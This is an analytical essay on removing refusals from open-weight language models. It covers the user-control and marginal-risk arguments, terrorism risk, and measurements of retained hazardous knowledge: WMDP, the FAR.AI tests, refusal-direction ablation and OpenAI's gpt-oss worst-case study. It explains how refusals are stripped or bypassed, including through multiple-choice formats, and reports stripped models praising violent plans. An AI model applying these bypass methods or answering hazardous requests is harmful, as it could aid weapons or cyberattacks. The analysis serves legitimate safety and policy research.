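People defend removing refusals with two arguments, which often appear together. The user control argument is that someone who runs a model on their own computer should decide what it answers. The marginal risk argument is that a model without refusals adds little danger because search engines, textbooks and other models already exist. A person can accept either argument without the other. For example, they may think these models are fairly dangerous and still believe that adults have a right to them.

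### Whose rules the model follows

Hartford (2023), who makes uncensored models, writes in *Uncensored Models* that a model on his own computer should answer his questions without arguing, just as a car goes where its driver wants and a knife cuts what its owner wants. He limits this claim to software that people run for themselves, and concedes that a public chatbot should resist questions about bombs and drugs.

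Hartford also argues that no company has the authority to set one standard for everybody. Many open models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its refusals and what he saw as a progressive American outlook. Muslims, Christians, Republicans, Democrats and people in other countries had no say in those choices. He would let each group add its own limits, and he thinks they need to start from a model without built-in limits.

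Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in more measured terms in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, while anyone who builds on an open model can decide differently. Others focus on the concentration of power. The developer of a tool for removing refusals warns in NPR's 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay that takes no side on whether to restrict open models, compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who rent it to serfs.

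Hartford says that users are responsible for what they do with a model's answers, as they are for what they do with a knife. That rule is reasonable when the possible harm is limited and a court can deal with it afterwards. It is much weaker when one person could injure thousands of others who never agreed to the risk. So although the argument from ownership doesn't depend on any fact about models, how far it should apply depends on how much harm a model could help someone do.

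### Harmless requests that models refuse

One practical argument for user control is that models refuse legitimate requests. Hartford gives an example from the training data of one open model. A user asks for help with a word puzzle framed as a spy story, where the last letters of some quotations about success must spell out a message. The sample answer is a refusal to assist with espionage. Hartford adds that many models won't help a novelist write a murderer or a torturer.

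Researchers have similar complaints. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that needed a model without safety filters because it simulated how people behave online, including their toxic remarks. A researcher told NPR that police may want to simulate a terrorist attack. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* lists access to models that don't refuse among the things that help people outside AI companies do safety research. An auditor who tests a model with its refusals removed is also a legitimate user.

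Another reason to remove refusals is political censorship. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. eWeek reports that Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* illustrates the problem with a question an investor might ask about how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia.

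Refusing to discuss Taiwan does not protect anyone from weapons, and a developer may be able to remove that refusal while leaving others in place. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal are partly separate, which makes this plausible, though the kinds also share a core. Neutrality is harder to achieve because someone has to judge which answers are unbiased. Perplexity, which promised "unbiased" answers, made that judgment itself for this model.

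Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes the best-documented case of refusals hindering security work in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines, which also let them work without sending the stolen credentials and the attacker's data to an outside provider.

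In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, says the safeguards "impaired defensive security". They did in this instance, but nobody had to remove GLM-5.2's refusals. The incident is evidence that strict safeguards can hinder defenders and that defenders benefit from open weights. It is weaker evidence that they benefit from models with their refusals removed. Providers could also give vetted defenders a less restrictive service, although the defenders would then have to send their data to the provider.

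The same caution applies to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August 2026. The letter defends the freedom to download and modify weights but concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It makes no case for removing refusals. Some signatories also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every extra model that needs its chips. Axios calls Anthropic the industry's clearest public sceptic of frontier open-weight models, but Anthropic's chief executive doesn't want a ban either. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Much of the dispute is therefore about which models have dangerous capabilities.

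Most of the users described here need fewer refusals in only one field. A novelist who wants a convincing murderer doesn't need a model that answers questions about pathogens. Removing every refusal is convenient because a single download then suits the novelist, the security analyst and the investor, but the same download also suits people with harmful aims.

### Danger compared with what?

The argument from marginal risk does not depend on these benefits. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. If a model with its refusals removed only repeats what is in a library book, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming.

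The analysis has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well society already defends against it. The fourth is to present evidence that open models make the harm worse. The last two are to assess how easily new defences could deal with the increase and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

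Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

They then worked through two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use AI too, and the provider of a closed model would struggle to tell a malicious search from a legitimate one. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but customised open models let people without editing skills make them of specific individuals on an ordinary laptop or phone. This second result rules out any general claim that removing safeguards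 adds little danger, so the case has to be made separately for each threat.

The low 2024 rating for vulnerability searches depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By May 2026, NPR was reporting that the most advanced closed models were getting good at writing code to exploit the weaknesses they found. Two months later, safeguards kept Hugging Face from using such models while it dealt with an attack. The rating may still be right, but confirming it would require redoing the analysis.

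The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency, adopted the same approach in a report of July 2024. NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal:

- It must be greater for powerful models with open weights than for equally powerful closed ones.
- It must be greater than the risk from weaker models and from other technologies, such as search engines.
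- It must come from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

On this basis, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them for now, and to keep the option of restricting some later. However, the agency also wrote that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

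Marginal risk is a different quantity from the safety gap. The safety gap compares one model with and without its refusals, whereas marginal risk compares the world with and without a release. Suppose a new model has an effective dangerous capability of 1% when intact and 59% when stripped. Its safety gap is 58 points. If people can already download a stripped model that scores 57%, the new one adds only 2 points to what is available. (The scores stand in for danger here, and real harm need not rise in step with them.)

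Small increases can add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. For example, if each of ten successive releases scores 2 points higher than the last, the total increase is 20 points. A developer can catch this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before anyone had a capable model with its refusals removed.

Marginal risk still has supporters. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Thinking Machines Lab used this kind of comparison to justify releasing Inkling. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, makes a related claim about a different danger, the loss of human control over AI: open models matter little there because the leading companies' internal systems are far ahead. (The writer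 discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.)

The argument lacks measurements to support it. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add to that from closed ones. This uncertainty doesn't favour either side, but it affects what an auditor should do, because a developer who claims that a stripped model adds little danger has to test it against the alternatives.

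### Would terrorists use it?

Much of the worry about models with their refusals removed concerns terrorism, and some terrorism specialists think that worry is overblown. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, start from the technologies terrorists have actually adopted. Terrorists adopt new communication technology early, but for attacks they mostly prefer things that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. The Provisional IRA, for example, built its bombs with a cheap Swiss timer made for motorists using parking meters.

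On this view, AI helps terrorist groups do some of their existing work faster, such as producing and translating propaganda or researching targets. Glazzard and colleagues find little evidence that a group could turn a model's answers into a new method of attack. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons still take great skill to make and use, and al-Qaeda has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability despite investing heavily in them. The article also cites an experiment in which plain requests produced material useful to terrorists almost as often as requests designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Removing refusals changes less when intact models already answer such requests.

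*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In *Pandemonium Narrative*, a study of Islamic State, Broekaert and Clarke find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe, but the likelier ones only moderately more severe. They add that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects.

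The sceptics' own criteria, however, can also support the view that terrorists have reason to use models with their refusals removed. Glazzard and colleagues draw on two published lists of what makes a technology attractive to violent groups, including being accessible, cheap, simple to use, concealable and customisable. A small model of this kind on a private laptop fits that description well. They also suggest that fear of surveillance may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI. Running a model offline removes much of that fear, because no provider keeps a log or can close the account.

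That reply makes a strong case about adoption and a weaker one about harm. By the article's own account, neither list has been validated against data, so a good fit with them has limited predictive value. The models that are cheapest to run are usually smaller and less capable, while a model with more dangerous knowledge may need hardware that is expensive and hard to hide. No model supplies the laboratory skill that a biological weapon requires. The privacy comes from running the weights locally, which is also possible with an intact model, while removing refusals makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

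A stripped model may also do harm without supplying any new information. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some stripped models respond to violent plans with praise, and that he worries about the effect on people who have no one else to talk to. The tool developer NPR interviewed compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use, but a search engine doesn't praise a user's plan. An analyst who compares only the information in the answers would miss this kind of marginal risk.

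*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for calm on the grounds that the first AI-assisted attacks will probably be small and that governments will then react hard. The attacks should start small because AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban also could not recall existing copies, so waiting for a warning works only if the models already released by then cannot cause a catastrophe.

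### Which claims evidence could settle

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much danger to accept for the sake of user control. Other parts of the dispute can be tested.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would bear on it |
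|---|---|---|
| People should control the software on their own computers | Value | Arguments about ownership and duties to others |
| No company should set one standard for everyone | Value | Arguments about who may set limits, and for whom |
| Models refuse many harmless requests | Empirical | Refusal rates on a representative set of harmless requests |
| Legitimate users need every refusal removed | Empirical | Whether they can do the same work after a narrower change |
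| A stripped model adds little to existing tools | Empirical | The same tasks attempted with the stripped model, with search engines and with earlier models |
| Terrorists will make little use of stripped models | Empirical | Seized devices, court records and interviews |
| Governments will react before a catastrophe | Forecast | How quickly capabilities grow compared with attacks and new laws |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Value | The answers to the empirical questions, and a view of what people owe one another |

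Evidence of terrorist use will arrive late, because investigators may learn that someone used a model offline only when they examine a suspect's computer. A lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring for local models with their refusals removed than for a chatbot whose provider keeps logs. NPR mentions a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model, but such a boast is poor evidence that anyone did so.

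## Does hazardous knowledge remain when refusals are removed?

The danger added by removing a model's refusals depends first on whether the model keeps its hazardous knowledge. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI published a systematic test of this. They tested 11 models before and after removing refusals, six from Meta's Llama-3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The models ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

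### How the study measured the two halves

An ideal test would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and compare its answers with correct ones written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one would reveal the dangerous answers. They therefore measured knowledge and compliance separately, then multiplied WMDP accuracy by compliance rate to estimate effective dangerous capability.

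For the knowledge half, the team used the probabilities that the model gives every possible next word or symbol just before it writes anything. They compared only the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable one as the model's choice, so a refusal could not lower the score.

For the compliance half, the team had a language model write open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used a safety filter to drop the harmless ones. That left 1,111 questions, 283 of them on biology. Another model then judged whether each response complied, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

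### What changed and what stayed the same

Among the intact Llama models, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose from 57% for the smallest to 85% for the largest. In chemistry it rose from 40% to 73%, and in cybersecurity from 36% to 62%. In every Llama model, and in every Qwen model except the smallest, deliberately removing refusals changed accuracy in each field by at most two percentage points.

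Four of the six intact Llama models complied with 3% or fewer of the biology requests, while the versions with refusals removed complied with 58% to 100%. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that Meta's safety training mainly made the models less willing to answer, without changing what they knew.

The team used more than one method to remove refusals, and not every method worked on every model. The table gives the biology results for one deliberate removal, which the team applied to all sizes of Llama.

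| Weights | Accuracy, intact → stripped | Compliance, intact → stripped | Effective dangerous capability, intact → stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

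An auditor who tested only the intact models would have seen almost no difference between the smallest and the largest (0.01 against 0.03). After refusals were removed, the largest scored twice as high as the smallest.

The study's main conclusion is that the safety gap widens as models grow. The table mostly supports this, except for a dip at 70 billion weights, where the intact model already complied with 18% of the requests. An earlier Llama of the same size complied with 39%. The trend also depends on how well the removal works. Another stripped version of the 8-billion model complied with 98% of requests and scored 0.73, higher than the 405-billion model in the table. The team could not make a good version of the largest model with that method, so its score is unknown.

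In the Qwen family, the gap also widened with model size, but largely because the small models refused less to begin with. The intact 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with 75% of biology requests, and the 72-billion-parameter model with 21%. The removal method used in the table raised the smaller model's score only from 0.50 to 0.53, while the larger model's rose from 0.18 to 0.77. A small safety gap can therefore mean either that a model has little hazardous knowledge or that it never refused much, so an auditor needs to report the model's score after removal as well as the gap.

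Removing refusals by accident also left the hazardous knowledge in place. When the team further trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama on harmless answers only, its compliance with biology requests rose from 3% to at least 60%, and its accuracy was still 85%.

Answering a multiple-choice question is easier than writing a good answer, so the team also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model judge the replies. Some versions with refusals removed did as well as the originals. But one version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama dropped from 93% to 70%, even though its WMDP accuracy in biology hadn't changed, so a model can keep its knowledge and still express it badly. The same removal lowered the score of the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, by only five points.

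### A worked example, with a correction for guessing

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 70% of WMDP questions correctly. It complies with 5% of harmful requests before its refusals are removed and 95% afterward.

- Intact: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- Stripped: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

The safety gap is 0.63, and all of it comes from compliance.

This calculation gives the model credit for lucky guesses. Every WMDP question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of them right. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives:

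k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For the invented model, k is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Its corrected scores are 0.03 when intact and 0.57 when stripped.

The correction matters much more for a model that has little hazardous knowledge. Suppose a second invented model answers only 30% of the questions correctly, and someone removes its refusals just as thoroughly. Its uncorrected score is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, which looks fairly dangerous. But k is only about 0.07, so the corrected score is 0.06. The two models comply equally often, and the first model's corrected score is nine times as high because it has more hazardous knowledge.

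Even this correction probably overestimates knowledge, because a model can beat random guessing without using any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The formula would count that as knowing 28% of the answers.

Replacing 0.25 with 0.46 in the formula shows how much this might matter, as if models used the longest-answer rule for every question they couldn't otherwise answer. The smallest Llama's score of 57% would then correspond to knowledge of 20% of the answers instead of 43%, and the largest model's 85% to 72% instead of 80%. Models are unlikely to follow the rule so consistently, so the true figures may lie in between. But both versions of the formula reduce the small models' scores more, which suggests that knowledge grows faster with size than the raw scores imply.

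O'Brien and colleagues dealt with the problem by making a stricter test. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868 questions.

### What a WMDP score stands in for

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test meant for anyone to use without learning anything dangerous from it. Each question covers a precursor, neighbour or component of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that seemed sensitive. A model with a high score therefore knows a lot about subjects close to weapons, but may or may not know how to make one.

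Li and colleagues trust low scores more than high ones, because a model that doesn't know the surrounding material probably can't help with a weapon, but one that does may still be unable to combine the steps. Low scores are less trustworthy when the developer has suppressed the model's knowledge. The same team lowered a model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% this way, and acknowledged that their method would not stop people with the weights from teaching the model the material again.

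Some evidence suggests that the harmless questions are a fair substitute for sensitive ones. While writing the test, the team set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights, did about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after the team suppressed the models' knowledge. But the sensitive questions were also multiple choice, so this doesn't show that a high-scoring model could write out a dangerous answer unaided.

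Multiplying two averages is also a problem because the product is accurate only if knowing and complying are unrelated. It would overstate the danger if a stripped model complied mainly when it didn't know the answer, and understate it if the model complied mainly when it did.

If both rates apply to the same questions, this error is small when compliance is near 0% or 100%. A stripped model that knew 70% of the answers and complied 95% of the time would answer between 65% (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) and 70% of the questions correctly. The intact model, which complies 5% of the time, would answer between 0% and 5% correctly. The gap would therefore be between 0.60 and 0.70 however knowledge and compliance were related, so the product's figure of 0.63 is close enough. The error can be larger when compliance is moderate. At 50% compliance, a model with the same knowledge could answer anywhere from 20%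 to 50% of the questions correctly.

A more serious weakness is that the two rates in the actual study came from different questions. The study measured knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options, and compliance with dangerous questions that gave no options. A model that gets 70% of the first kind right may do much worse on the second. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would then overestimate the danger.

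### Why multiple choice bypasses refusal

The format of WMDP also affects whether a model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues found in a November 2026 study that WMDP accuracy gives almost no information about refusal, and they examined the models' internals to find out why.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and one can estimate after each layer what it is about to write. When Llama-3.1-8B received a hazardous question without answer options, the estimated probability of a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11. When the same question was multiple choice, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal never built up.

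The instruction to reply with a single letter mattered more than the answer options. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the estimated probability of a refusal was about 0.5 with the options alone and about 0.05 with the instruction added.

To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, the team disabled the parts of the model that contributed most to the choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. This supports the competition hypothesis, but the effect was small, and refusal did not return in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

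Refusal has almost no effect on WMDP scores, so an auditor can use the intact model's score as a reasonable estimate of what a stripped version would know, without having to make one. Measuring compliance still requires open-ended questions, and Epifantsev and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test together. They cite Gringras (2026), in which safety scores shifted by 5 to 20 percentage points when the same items appeared in a different format.

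The finding also makes FAR.AI's stable accuracy scores less surprising. The format had already bypassed most refusals, and the team's scoring method ignored the rest, so removing refusals could not have revealed much more knowledge. The stable scores are good evidence that the removal did not damage the models' knowledge, but they don't show how much of it a model without refusals would include in a written answer.

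Tests that require written answers or long tasks don't bypass refusal like this, so testers have to handle refusals another way. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes for AI testing, disabled the safeguards of the American closed models they used for comparison in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), to measure those models' full capability.

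### Newer and more capable models

Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024, and open models have improved a great deal since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives biology results for 13 newer open models, including the company's own Beam, which has 501 billion weights, and two of the strongest Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The company tested all 13 as released, with their refusals intact.

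One test has 100 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts worry about. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than on WMDP. Expert biologists answered questions matched to their specialities, and their median score was below 31%. All 13 models scored higher, from 48% to 61%. Beam scored highest, but four other models were within about a point of it.

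The models refused much less consistently. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk biology requests, about 250 related to catastrophic harm and the rest to legitimate research that someone could exploit. One model refused 77%, Beam 65% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61%. The other ten refused 36% or fewer. So most of these models, straight from their developers, gave a substantive response to most of the dangerous requests, although the test counted incomplete and incorrect responses as substantive.

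For those ten models, a refusal-removing component has less left to remove. A rough calculation in the style of the FAR.AI study shows the difference. An intact model with 60% accuracy that refuses 36% of requests scores 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.38, and stripping it can raise that to 0.60 at most. Beam, with 61% accuracy, scores 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.21 and could rise to 0.61. Beam's refusals hold back more, so someone who removes them gains more. (The two tests use different questions, so these figures have the same weakness as FAR.AI's.)

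Beam also shows why an auditor should check refusals separately in each field. It refused or redirected the user on 88.9% of the company's own broad set of harmful requests, but on only 64.6% of the high-risk biology requests. The company filtered personal data and sexual content out of Beam's pretraining text, and says future models will have filters aimed at individual kinds of harm. Beam's refusals are therefore probably the main thing in its weights that keeps its knowledge of pathogens from users.

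Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which in its framework means no material change from comparable open models. The rating again rests on the marginal risk argument. Beam came first in the pathogen test, but rival models contain nearly as much hazardous knowledge.

The company didn't test stripped versions of the 13 models, so none of this is direct evidence about them. A test of 96 advanced biology questions that required written answers gives a hint. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate of the 13. Leaving those refusals out raised its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8% (biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%). Refusals therefore concealed very little of Beam's ability on this test, but the questions covered advanced research in general and were not chosen for being hazardous. The grading is also questionable, because a jury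 of three models marked the answers and decided which biology requests each model had refused, and all three were among the 13 models tested.

The company also ran a small trial to see whether this knowledge would help novices. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a pandemic virus in a laboratory, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans on paper, and 17 of the 20 got zero. Both models had comfortably beaten the expert benchmark on pathogens, so they had plenty of relevant knowledge. But their refusals had apparently not been removed, and it is unclear from the scores how many plans failed because a model declined to help.

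## Does an answer amount to real help?

Most of the novices in Reflection AI's trial produced worthless plans, even though their models contained a great deal of information about pathogens. A model can give knowledgeable answers without bringing the user much closer to a goal. Willingness, accuracy and uplift therefore need separate measurements. Willingness, which the compliance rate measures, is whether a model attempts the task. Accuracy is whether the answer is correct and complete enough to work. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it, so it depends on the person's skills and other tools as well as on the model.

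### What a high compliance rate proves

A high compliance rate is evidence only that a model will answer, not that its answers are correct. Suppose a project needs five correct answers in a row from a model with its refusals removed. The model complies with 95% of requests, and the person asking can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If 60% of the answers are right, each step has a 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 chance of success, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.57⁵, or about 6%. If 90% of the answers are right, that chance rises to about 46%.

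Suppose also that the same person would succeed 4% of the time with only a search engine. The uplift is then 2 percentage points in the first case and 42 in the second, with the same compliance rate in both. (Real people check answers and try again, which improves their odds. They also fail at practical steps that no written answer can do for them.)

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured both willingness and skill. They tested three small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion weights) on 30 defensive security tasks such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. Suppressing the refusal direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47. The average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, and suppressing a random direction instead gave 0.47. In a smaller pilot, suppressing the refusal direction lowered the security scores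 of all three models by 0.08 to 0.12.

The gain was small partly because the intact models refused only 17% of the security tasks. The edit reduced this to 11%, so newly attempted tasks could add at most about 0.06 to the score. The models mainly lacked skill, and adapters trained on security tasks raised the average score to 0.87, although that figure may overstate their benefit. When the researchers checked four repairs by running the code, the intact and edited models each passed one, and a model with a task-trained adapter passed two.

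The rise in unsafe compliance is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only 30 responses, ten from each of three models. The number marked unsafe rose from 3 to 14. A set of rules marked a response as unsafe if it didn't refuse and used procedural language, but nobody established that any of the 14 would have worked.

Isaac and Gervais set out what a tester may claim from each pattern of results. If refusals fall but task success stays the same, the tester may claim only that refusals fell. To claim that the model became more useful, the tester also needs higher task scores and stable general ability. By this standard, advertising a model on a download page as having no refusals doesn't show whether its answers are any good.

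### Side effects on the answers

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* reports that removing refusals made models more optimistic in a betting experiment covering 21,600 decisions about 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange. The edited Gemma model bet on rises more often than the intact one. In weeks when the market rose, its bets on large companies gained 0.57% on average, while the intact model's lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, the edited model's bets lost 0.61% and the intact model's gained 0.05%. No version of either model beat buying the shares and holding them. A tester who had looked only at the rising weeks would have mistaken the edited model's optimism for greater skill.

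Other changes appeared in only one model. The intact Qwen model chose the shortest time horizon, one week, for about 95% of its decisions, and the edited one for about 55%. The edited Gemma model named a concrete price or level that would change its decision 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the intact model.

The edited models' self-criticism was longer but contained fewer words of doubt. If the same happens with hazardous questions, a novice could find it harder to spot a wrong answer, and an edited model would help them less than one would expect from its accuracy. This is speculation, since the experiment dealt only with shares.

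The experiment also shows how easily a tester can mistake a packaging fault for an effect of removing refusals. One edited model came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions. The researcher threw out that run and collected all 5,400 of the model's decisions again. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed in different ways, and the cleaner experiment overturned its main finding. Anyone testing a stripped model from a public download page should check for such faults before concluding that the removal made it better or worse.

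### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Its researchers made one version that refused almost nothing. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and gave them web browsing. The main results therefore reflect the combined effect of removing refusals and adding capability.

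In one biology test, models wrote long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model graded the answers using detailed marking instructions. The release version scored zero because it refused every question, so its score didn't measure accuracy. The version trained for biology scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. That version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser.

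The researchers compared this version with a non-refusing form of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The modified gpt-oss was one point better on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average.

The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but mostly by small margins over DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had a clear lead only on a troubleshooting test based on laboratory protocols that experts had used themselves and that were not online. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without substantially advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

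The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with the rivals and probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens the finding that its marginal gain was small.

The claim about absolute danger is weaker. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Since the modified gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, it seemed to fall below the threshold too. But the study involved no novices, and most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for the hard steps. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's tests provided an outside check.

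Removing refusals did not improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity results, because the original model never refused on the tests. Extra training slightly improved its results on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model tested, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints.

### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI's comparison with o3 is out of date because open models have since become much stronger. The American institute CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had similar overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

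Researchers usually express the distance between open and closed models as a lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

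Others have measured the lag with different tests. The *Open-weight models* page from the research group Epoch AI collects the group's findings, including an average general lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Two sources give figures for cybersecurity: *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

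| Source | When | Field | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | about 3 months |

The rows can't be read as a trend because each source used different tests. Within its own results, AISI did find that the gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. Raschka's figures for the general lag show no such pattern: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B at release, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Open models seem to have kept pace with closed ones without catching up.

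Even if the lag stays constant, the public gets access to more capable models every month. If closed models improve quickly, an open model three months behind today can be far more dangerous than one that was two months behind in 2024. The lag is also an average over many tasks, and AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. None of the four measurements covers biology separately.

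Cybersecurity provides the clearest evidence of change, because a tester can check an attack by running it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The task differed from OpenAI's simulated networks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the newer one is hard to describe as marginal help for someone who couldn't write such an attack.

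Smaller models matter too, since few people can run the largest ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models' performance within a year. If that still holds, a model with its refusals removed, running on a home computer, could soon have general abilities that only the leading companies' models have today.

OpenAI compared one model with the alternatives available in August 2025. A model today could offer an equally small gain over its alternatives and still be much more dangerous in absolute terms.

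### When an intact model already helps

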